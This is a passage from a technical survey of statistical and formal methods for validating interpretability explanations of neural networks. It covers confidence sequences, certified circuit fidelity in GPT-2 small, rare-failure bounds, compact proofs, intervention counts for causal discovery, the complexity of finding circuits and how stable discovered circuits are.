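Researchers often check their results after 100 runs, then 200, and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. A fixed-sample confidence interval is valid only if they choose the number of runs in advance. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true effect, and a researcher who stops at the first striking result is more likely to stop when the interval is wrong. For 95% intervals based on the normal distribution, ten equally spaced checks raise the chance of at least one miss from 5% to about 19%.

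A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the truth. The researcher may therefore look after every run and stop for any reason. The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee gives sample size $n$ a share of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$, and computing a Hoeffding interval with error rate $\delta_n$ at each $n$ completes the sequence. The table compares the number of runs this requires with the fixed-sample requirement at 95% confidence.

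| Margin | One effect, runs fixed in advance | Each of 144 heads, runs fixed in advance | One effect, checked after every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 433 | 889 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,732 | 4,172 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 43,294 | about 139,400 |

Permission to stop at any time is expensive here, partly because this method ignores how much the scores vary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a method that adapts to the variation. For every candidate value $m$ of the average, a statistician starts with a capital of 1 and bets against $m$. After $n$ runs with scores $S_1, \ldots, S_n$, the capital is

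$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(S_t - m)\big),$$

where the statistician chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing $S_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. For 95% confidence, the statistician rules out every $m$ for which the capital has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

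For example, suppose we want to rule out an average recovery of 0.9 and always stake $\lambda = 0.5$. A score of 1 multiplies the capital by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.05$, and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.55, which cancels the gain from about 12 scores of 1. If nine scores in ten are 1, the average factor is $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If every score is 1, the capital passes 20 after 62 runs.

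Asiaee adjusts the stakes from run to run but never lets them exceed 0.5, so this example gives nearly the minimum number of runs for his experiments. When he compared a network with an identical copy of itself, certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 64 runs with betting and 889 with the simpler confidence sequence.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method assumes only that each score has the same expected value given all the earlier ones, which is weaker than full independence. Near-duplicate prompts still violate this assumption, because a low score on one prompt lowers the expected score on its paraphrase.

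### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee applied both kinds of confidence sequence to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. He restored between 3 and 13 heads from the clean run in a corrupted run and recorded the clipped recovery, with a limit of 2,000 runs per circuit. The table shows how many runs it took for the lower end of the 95% confidence sequence to reach each threshold.

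| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The 13-head circuit needed 102 runs with betting and 1,875 with the version of Hoeffding that permits constant checking. For a recovery of 0.972, a fixed-sample Hoeffding interval would lie entirely above 0.90 with about 356 runs, if the researcher had committed to that number beforehand. Much of the apparent advantage of betting therefore comes from the extra runs that the simple error-sharing rule requires, although 102 is still well below 356.

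These results answer a narrow question precisely. Three name movers are enough to restore 96% of the clean behaviour, but their stored outputs contain the name that the clean run computed. Asiaee says that his method addresses estimation and leaves identification open.

His other experiment shows how much the result depends on the intervention distribution. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognise handwritten digits, then compressed the second layer in several ways. For each test he drew two images and swapped each remaining unit's value between them with probability $p$, in both the original network and the compressed one. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the two networks then predicted the same digit. The table gives results for networks that kept 256 of the 512 units.

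| Compression method | Fidelity, $p = 0.5$ | Fidelity, $p = 0.1$ | Runs to certify 0.90 at $p = 0.1$, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.90 at $p = 0.1$, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units using fitted linear formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

A mild test ($p = 0.1$) swaps about 26 of the 256 units, and a severe test ($p = 0.5$) swaps about 128. A compressed network with a certified fidelity above 0.90 under mild swaps can therefore disagree with the original on a third or more of the severe tests. Severe swaps test more of the mechanism, but they mix two images' activations so thoroughly that many of the resulting states may never occur naturally. Under mild swaps, even removing half the units at random passed at 0.90, so passing is weak evidence for any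 particular explanation.

The choice of score mattered only under severe swaps. For $p$ up to 0.2, three ways of measuring disagreement gave overlapping intervals. At $p = 0.5$, counting different predictions gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a clipped distance between the output probabilities gave 0.578, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

Asiaee also tested whether the sequences contain the true value as often as they should. In each of 500 repetitions, he examined the interval after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The betting sequences contained the true value in 93.0% of repetitions at the 90% level, 96.6% at the 95% level and 99.2% at the 99% level, so coverage was at or above the nominal level, as he states. The test used one compressed network and at most 2,000 runs per repetition.

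### Comparing explanations and searching for failures

To compare two circuits, a researcher can run both on the same prompts with the same interventions and average the differences. Some prompts are hard for both circuits, and taking differences removes that shared variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_1 - S_2) = \mathrm{Var}(S_1) + \mathrm{Var}(S_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_1, S_2).$$

If both scores have variance 0.04 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of their difference is 0.008, compared with 0.08 if they were uncorrelated, so a tenth of the runs give the same precision. Asiaee used this method to compare merging units with removing them at random, and found a difference of 0.033. The Hoeffding margin was 0.067, which is too wide to show which method is better, but the betting margin was 0.016, so that interval excludes zero.

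Pairing helps less when the outputs are random. For a programming test of 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4% for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2% if the researcher also averages over repeated answers to each problem. Experiments that measure logits avoid this noise.

Researchers also want to test where they expect failures, but a plain average of those tests overstates how common failures are. Suppose 90% of the interventions in the target distribution are of type A and never fail, while 10% are of type B and fail half the time. The true failure rate is 5%, but a researcher who tests both types equally often will see failures in about 25% of runs.

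Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each score by a weight, which is the intervention's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the search. Here a type B run gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and the weighted average returns to 5%. The researcher may change the search after every result, as long as they fix the probabilities before the next run. Asiaee prevents very large weights by drawing a share $1-\alpha$ of the tests from the target distribution, which limits every weight to $1/(1-\alpha)$.

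Asiaee compared ordinary random sampling with an adaptive search that favoured units whose disturbance had often led to disagreement, using five random seeds. The search did not reduce the median number of runs. Random sampling took a median of 88 runs to show that a poor compression had a fidelity below 0.70, while the search took 118, although the search was faster for three of the five seeds. Certifying a good compression at 0.90 took a median of 1,217 runs with random sampling and 3,800 with the search. Asiaee concludes that adaptive search is better suited to finding failures than to certifying success. But the poor compression failed on about 45% of ordinary tests, so random sampling found failures immediately. A fairer trial would use a compression that fails on one test in a thousand.

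### Rare failures

An average close to 1 is compatible with complete failure on a small class of inputs. If failures occur with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Observing no failures in 3,000 runs therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1%. This is much tighter than Hoeffding's one-sided bound of 2.2%, because outcomes vary little when the failure rate is near zero. The bound covers only how often failures occur under the tested distribution. It doesn't limit how badly the explanation fails on the worst input, or establish that no input makes it fail. The rarity of failing inputs under that distribution also offers little protection against someone who deliberately searches for one.

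Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, and bounding it at one in a billion takes about 3 billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the probability is far below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

One alternative is to split the rare event into more likely steps. Suppose the model outputs a certain word only when that word's score is extremely high. A researcher can estimate how often the score passes a low threshold, then how often inputs that pass it also pass a higher one, and so on. Six steps that each have probability one in ten multiply to one in a million, and each step needs far fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a method for probabilities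 between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It also warns about methods that remove correlations between activations and then treat the activations as independent. The activations can still be dependent, and the resulting estimates tend to be too high for rare events.

Another approach is to calculate the average from the network's weights instead of sampling it. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes this for catastrophic outputs, which random sampling would take an extremely long time to find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder to analyze. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* studies three tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The center's researchers fully understand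 the smallest network but not the largest, which has 432 parameters according to the summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). These calculations also produce estimates, and their accuracy depends on how well the approximations match the network.

### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, while a random sample covers only the inputs it includes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

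This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to, almost regardless of order. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs. One of these proofs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the least favourable order. The table gives the accuracy that each type of proof guarantees and the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

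| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average over the networks | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the explanation to check still fewer cases | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee has no sampling error, but it applies only to average accuracy. An accuracy of 95.31% would allow about 787,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't identify them.

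A proof also tests an explanation more severely than ordinary ablation. The researcher must assume that the unexplained parts take the values most harmful to the result, rather than replace them with their average. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends judging an explanation by how tight a bound it gives and how short the proof is. Length matters because a proof that runs the network on every input gives a perfect bound but explains nothing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this objection to earlier work that enumerated all the inputs of a small network trained on modular arithmetic, and adds that enumeration is infeasible for larger inputs.

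The difficulty grows with depth. Suppose an explanation reproduces the activations of layer $l-1$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the next layer can stretch a difference between activations by a factor of at most $K_l$, and the explanation adds a new error $e_l$ there. The error after that layer is then at most

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

If each of 12 layers adds a new error of 0.01 and $K_l = 2$ throughout, the bound on the final error is about 41, even though the real errors may largely cancel. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and it reduced the accuracy they could guarantee with some of their own shortcuts to almost zero.

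Later work tried to improve the explanations and automate the proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a 2025 result for networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. Researchers still had to write these proofs by hand. The 2026 paper shows how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds for individual MLP layers, but its bound for the whole model was too loose to be useful.

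In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's on every input in a small region around given images. They join the circuit and the network into one program with a shared input. A verifier, software that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks whether the difference between the two outputs always stays within a tolerance. They compare the resulting circuits with ones that passed the same test only on sampled inputs.

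On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits met the tolerance throughout the region, compared with 100% of the proven ones. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a sampled circuit. The experiments used small vision networks, and the guarantee does not cover images outside the region.

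The choice of replacement values has the same weakness. Hadad and colleagues built circuits with zero or mean ablation, then allowed the removed parts to take any values they could have on nearby images. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance. A verifier can check all those values at once, so this kind of proof covers a continuous range of interventions as well as inputs.

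Verification of language models has so far covered single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined how replacing input words with synonyms affects SAEs and transcoders (similar models that imitate an MLP layer). They searched for bad inputs to get a lower bound on the worst reconstruction error, and used a verifier to prove an upper bound. In layer 6 of GPT-2, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of an SAE's 20 most active features stay among the top 20 under all such replacements.

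The other 17 or 18 may not always change, since the proof may be too conservative. The SAE is not necessarily at fault either, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction in 21% of cases. The verifier could not track the inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set of possible activations at each layer from activations they had observed. The guarantee does not cover inputs whose activations fall outside that set.

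Finite checks can in principle settle a claim about infinitely many inputs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. A researcher could therefore write an explanation as a second transformer and verify that its outputs always match the original's, though the internal steps might still differ. But the check has to include every string up to that length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ strings of length ten.

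## How many different interventions are needed to recover causal structure?

Running one ablation on a million inputs measures its average effect precisely, but doesn't by itself predict the effect of a different ablation. A study therefore needs both enough inputs for each intervention and enough distinct interventions. Researchers in causal discovery have worked out how many distinct interventions are needed when the causal graph is unknown. Their results apply only partly to neural networks, because researchers already know the network's graph.

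### Randomising a variable

Suppose $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $X$ copies $Z$, and $Y = X + 2Z$. In the recorded data, $Y$ is 3 when $X$ is 1 and 0 when $X$ is 0. But raising $X$ alone by 1 raises $Y$ by only 1, because the other 2 comes from $Z$.

Now suppose an experimenter sets $X$ by tossing a coin. Half the cases with $X = 1$ then have $Z = 0$ and half have $Z = 1$, so $Y$ averages $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$. In the cases with $X = 0$, $Y$ averages $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$. The difference is 1, the true effect, and the experimenter never had to record $Z$.

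When a coin toss sets $X$, $X$ no longer depends on $Z$, so this experiment can't show that $Z$ normally affects $X$. Recovering a whole graph takes several experiments, and Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*.

Experimenters can work out the causal structure one pair of variables at a time. An experiment that randomises exactly one of the two shows whether that variable directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are directly linked, but often not in which direction. An experiment that randomises both gives no information about their link. To determine whether and in which direction two variables are directly linked, the experimenter can randomise each variable alone in turn, or randomise one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

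If each experiment randomises one variable, $N - 1$ experiments are enough to recover the causal structure among $N$ variables (when $N$ is more than 2). In the worst case, all $N - 1$ are needed, even if the experimenter chooses each experiment after seeing the previous results.

Independently randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. Eight variables, for example, can be labelled in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so these three experiments test every pair in at least one direction. But they always randomise variable 111, so they never show what affects it. A fourth experiment, which randomises nothing, fills this gap. For $N$ variables, $\lfloor \log_2(N) \rfloor + 1$ experiments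 are enough.

For 144 variables, that is 8 experiments instead of 143. If the experimenter can randomise at most eight variables at a time, the bound is 44 experiments.

Eberhardt and colleagues make the no-cancellation assumption and assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops. They also assume that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment. That would require unlimited data, so their numbers concern only identification.

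### Hidden causes and finite samples

Even if nobody records $Z$ in the example above, an experimenter can still detect it. The average of $Y$ is 3 when $X$ happens to be 1, but 2 when the experimenter sets $X$ to 1, and this difference reveals a common cause. Checking every pair of variables separately in a similar way would take a number of interventions that grows with $n^2$.

Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim (2017), in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, reduced this by working in two stages. Their algorithm first learns the graph of the recorded variables and then finds the hidden causes. Kocaoglu and colleagues bound the total number of interventions by a constant times

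$$d\log^2 n + d^2\log n,$$

where $d$ is the degree of the graph, the largest number of links that any variable has. The saving depends on $d$ being small. If almost every variable is linked to almost every other, $d$ is close to $n$ and the bound is worse than $n^2$. A reviewer of *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables* considered the algorithms mostly of theoretical value, because they require interventions on any chosen set of variables and perfect knowledge of which variables are independent.

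*Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) assumes finite samples instead of perfect knowledge. In one example close to interpretability, an engineer simulates an electronic circuit, builds it, and wants to check the simulator's predictions with a few experiments, such as holding some voltages fixed. The engineer knows the circuit's layout, but the parts may behave differently than they did in the simulation.

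Two causal models are $\varepsilon$-close if no intervention makes the probability of any event differ between them by more than $\varepsilon$. When each of the $n$ variables has few direct causes and hidden causes connect only small groups of variables, the number of distinct interventions needs to grow only with $\log n$. Testing a proposed model takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples per intervention, and learning one from scratch takes about $n^2/\varepsilon^4$. With $n = 144$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, testing takes 14,400 samples per intervention and learning takes about 207 million, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

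The logarithm appears because one intervention can test many variables at once. Suppose every variable is 0 or 1, has two direct causes, and shares no hidden causes with the others. The experiments then only need to show how each variable responds to all four settings of its causes, because Acharya and colleagues prove that keeping the error in each mechanism small limits the error of the whole model.

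A random intervention leaves each variable free, sets it to 0 or sets it to 1, with equal probability. If each variable has two direct causes, the chance that a given variable is free while its causes are set to a given pair of values is 1 in 27. With 144 variables there are 576 such cases, and 248 random interventions cover them all with a probability of at least 95%. With 14,400 variables, 370 are enough. But if each of 144 variables has ten direct causes, about 2.6 million are needed. Acharya and colleagues prove that, whatever the scheme, the number of interventions must grow exponentially with the number of direct causes in the worst case.

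Their test accepts an exactly correct model with a probability of at least two thirds, but it may reject one that is very nearly correct. This also limits its use in interpretability, because a simplified explanation of a neural network is almost never exact. A rejection would not show whether the explanation was slightly or badly wrong.

### What is unknown inside a network

The code that runs a trained network already specifies the kind of causal graph that Eberhardt and colleagues set out to recover. This graph is also dense, so bounds that assume few direct causes per variable are of little help. For example, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads a sum that includes the outputs of 132 earlier heads.

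Researchers don't know which components matter for a behaviour, or in which combinations. For a given pair of inputs, each set of ablated heads produces one exact output. Without making assumptions, a researcher would have to test every set to predict all their effects. The last column below uses 738 inputs per ablation, which is enough to estimate one average effect to within 0.05 when scores lie between 0 and 1.

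| Heads ablated together | Distinct ablations | Runs with 738 inputs each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 106,272 |
| Two | 10,296 | 7.6 million |
| Three | 487,344 | 360 million |
| Any number | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ | about $2 \times 10^{46}$ |

Testing all pairs is practical for a small model, and testing all triples is possible but takes a lot of compute. For larger groups, researchers have to assume something about how the effects combine.

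### Additive effects

If the effects of different heads simply add, 144 single ablations and one run with no ablation are enough to predict the result of every joint ablation. A researcher can check this by ablating several heads together and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their individual effects.

GPT-2 small fails this check on indirect object identification. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured separate effects of 4.75 for the circuit's 26 heads and 1.44 for the other 118. These add up to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by only 3.68.

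A match would have been weaker evidence than this mismatch, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in a single set. Checking many random sets of different sizes is safer. Additivity also depends on the output measure. If two heads each add 1 to the logit difference, they generally do not add equal amounts to the correct name's probability.

### Low-order interactions

A weaker assumption is that heads interact only in pairs. The single and pairwise ablations, plus one ordinary run, then determine everything, which takes 10,441 distinct conditions. If $E(S)$ is the effect of ablating a set $S$, the prediction for three heads is

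$$E(abc) = E(ab) + E(ac) + E(bc) - E(a) - E(b) - E(c).$$

Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three components are active, and all three start active. Ablating one changes nothing, and ablating any two lowers the output by 1. The formula predicts that ablating all three will lower the output by 3, but it falls by only 1. The single and pairwise results already give reason to doubt the prediction here, because each pair's effect differs from the sum of its members' separate effects.

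There is no such warning with a threefold backup, where any one of three components is enough to keep the output at 1. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, so the formula predicts no effect from ablating all three, but doing so lowers the output by 1. Only a test that ablates three or more components together can expose the error.

Testing random triples puts an upper bound on how common such errors are. If 300 random triples all match their predictions, the share of triples that don't match is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But 1% of the 487,344 triples is about 4,900, and one of them could contain the mechanism the researcher is looking for.

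### Sparse structure

If only a few heads matter, a researcher can find them by ablating large groups. Number the heads from 1 to 144 in binary, which takes eight digits, and for each digit ablate all the heads that have a 1 in that position. If exactly one head matters, the output changes only when that head is ablated, so the eight results give the digits of its number, and the researcher needs eight ablations instead of 144. If five heads matter, there are about 481 million possible sets of five, and telling them apart takes at least 29 yes-or-no tests.

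The eight-ablation design fails if two heads matter. If they are heads 1 and 2, the results are the same as if head 3 alone mattered. Ablating only head 3 would distinguish the two cases. A more general check is to ablate everything outside the proposed set, since any change in the output shows that something outside it matters. In GPT-2 small, the fall of 1.44 after ablating the other 118 heads shows that the 26-head circuit is incomplete by this standard.

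Group tests can also miss heads whose effects oppose each other. With unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, corrupting head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, while corrupting head 10.7 raises it by 1.25. If these effects add, corrupting both heads together raises it by only 0.04. Testing the same heads in different random groups makes it unlikely that two opposing effects will cancel in every test.

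Some methods use sparsity to avoid interventions altogether. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, which infers connections from recorded activations and uses the known order of the layers to direct them. The paper compares it with EAP-IG, a leading method based on interventions, and concludes that which one needs less compute depends on the number of locations under study. Even when CircuitLasso needs less, it still has the limits of observational data, so the circuit it finds needs to be tested by ablation.

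### The difficulty of finding small circuits

A researcher may need only one small circuit that works, rather than the effect of every set, but finding one can still be extremely hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computing time grows with network size. They treated each neuron of a multilayer perceptron (a network made only of ordinary neuron layers) as a separate component.

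Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output when all the other neurons are removed. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A necessary circuit is a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks them all. They also describe a necessary circuit informally as the neurons that belong to every circuit for a behaviour, which is a different condition. For example, when both inputs to an OR gate are active, either input is sufficient, so neither belongs to every sufficient circuit. The pair is still a necessary circuit under the formal definition.

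The table uses two terms from complexity theory. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. It is NP-complete if a computer can also check a proposed solution efficiently. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

| Goal | For given inputs | For every possible input |
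|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| A minimal sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A necessary circuit of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Efficient | Unknown |

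Finding a sufficient circuit is hard only when its size is limited, because the whole network is always sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard in shallow networks. They also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, including methods that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

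If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, these results mean that no efficient method can find small circuits in every network. They do not show that the search is hard in any particular trained network. Training may produce networks with clearly separated parts, where simple searches work well.

Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but believe the evidence is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak, because the same failures could occur in a network whose circuits are easy to find if researchers chose unsuitable replacement values or too few inputs.

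Because the problem is NP-complete, a computer can translate it into a large logic puzzle, and programs for such puzzles often solve practical cases quickly despite the worst-case result. A researcher who already has a candidate circuit can check it on a given input by running the network and the circuit once each. Proving that no smaller circuit exists is much harder, and for a claim about every possible input, even checking one candidate can be hard.

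The narrower question of whether a few chosen components are irrelevant can also be manageable. If a researcher suspects that ten particular heads are irrelevant on a given input, including as backups for one another, they can ablate every non-empty subset of the ten, which takes 1,023 runs. Adolfi and colleagues show that the computation needed for this kind of check depends mainly on the number of suspected components, not on the size of the network.

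### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit. If the circuit works with all 144 heads and fails with none, then removing the heads one at a time, in any order, must reach a head whose removal breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a head in about eight tests. That head and all the later ones form a working circuit, but it may contain many heads that do nothing.

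Hadad and colleagues distinguish this from three stricter standards, using a small network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining all six outputs with $\oplus$ gives $x_2$, because the repeated terms cancel.

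| Standard | Requirement, besides working | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | The first five |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | The second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | The first |

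A search that removes one component at a time can drop the sixth component and then stop because removing any other would break the circuit, even though the first component alone would be enough. The number of tests is proportional to the number of components if the search checks each one once, but it can be proportional to the square of that number, about 20,000 for 144 heads, if the search repeats until every remaining component is essential.

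One pass is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. GPT-2 small seems to lack this property under ordinary ablation. Its logit difference is about 1.1 higher with all 144 heads ablated than with only the 118 heads outside the circuit active, so adding heads can make the output worse.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making the test stricter. The circuit must match the network on every input in a region, even when the removed parts are set to any values they could take on a region at least as large. The proof also requires that any mixture of two possible internal states is itself possible. This condition is demanding because activations in trained networks usually depend on one another.

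Under monotonicity, failures also limit how small a circuit can be. If ablating a pair of heads breaks the full network, every working circuit must contain at least one head of that pair. Hadad and colleagues call any set of heads with this property a blocking set. If the blocking sets found so far are $\{a, b\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{d\}$, every working circuit needs at least two heads, and the smallest candidate is $\{b, d\}$. The researcher then tests this candidate, and if it works, no smaller circuit exists.

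Finding the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it. The search for blocking sets can stop early and still give a valid lower limit on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three components, which for 144 heads would mean at most 497,784 tests. On small image-recognition networks, some circuits found by a single one-at-a-time pass matched this limit in size, which proves that no smaller circuit could pass the test.

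## Does circuit discovery give the same answer twice?

Proving that a circuit is as small as possible is practical only for small networks. In language models, researchers usually rank connections by estimated effect and keep the top ones. The circuit they publish comes from one set of prompts and one choice of settings, and a second search on similar prompts may return a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a discovered circuit as an estimate and measures how much it varies.

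### From edge scores to a circuit

An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each attention head's three inputs separately. To find a circuit, a researcher scores every edge on each model input, averages each edge's scores over those inputs, and keeps the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. The researcher then prunes any edges that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit.

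The exact score of edge $e$ is the corruption effect of replacing its value on the clean input $x$ with its value on the corrupted input $x'$:

$$S(e) = Y(x) - Y(x, M_e(x')).$$

Computing this for every edge on 1,000 inputs takes about 32 million patched runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids them by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the output's gradient, as Guo and colleagues did for SAE features:

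$$S_{\mathrm{EAP}}(e) = \big[M_e(x) - M_e(x')\big]^\top \nabla_{M_e} Y(x).$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, so each input needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. But the gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes around a single point. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

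The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at $K$ points on a straight line between the two inputs:

$$S_{\mathrm{IG}}(e) = \big[M_e(x) - M_e(x')\big]^\top \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{M_e} Y(x^k), \qquad x^k = x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x').$$

The model represents each word as a vector, so there are points between two sentences. If $a$ rises evenly along the line between them, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $a$ gives the correct score of 1.

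Averaging EAP scores over more inputs reduces sampling error, but the average approaches the mean of the approximate scores, not the mean of the exact effects.

### Edges near the cutoff

Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.11 and 0.10, and the circuit has room for only one. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error of their difference is $0.01\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.014. The true difference is 0.71 times that standard error, so the weaker edge ranks higher in about 24% of samples. Two independent samples lead to different choices of edge 36% of the time. With four times as many inputs per sample, the weaker edge ranks higher in about 8% of samples.

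Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge on individual inputs in GPT-2 small for two tasks, indirect object identification and Greater-Than (choosing a later year to complete a date range). The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. For edge attribution patching (EAP) scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They conclude that these low signal-to-noise ratios make it hard to identify a stable circuit from a finite sample.

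An edge's average can still be precise when its values vary widely across inputs. With 1,000 independent inputs, the standard error of the average is 1.6% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 3.2% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Edges with averages well above the cutoff should then appear in almost every circuit, while those close to it appear in some and not others.

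### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

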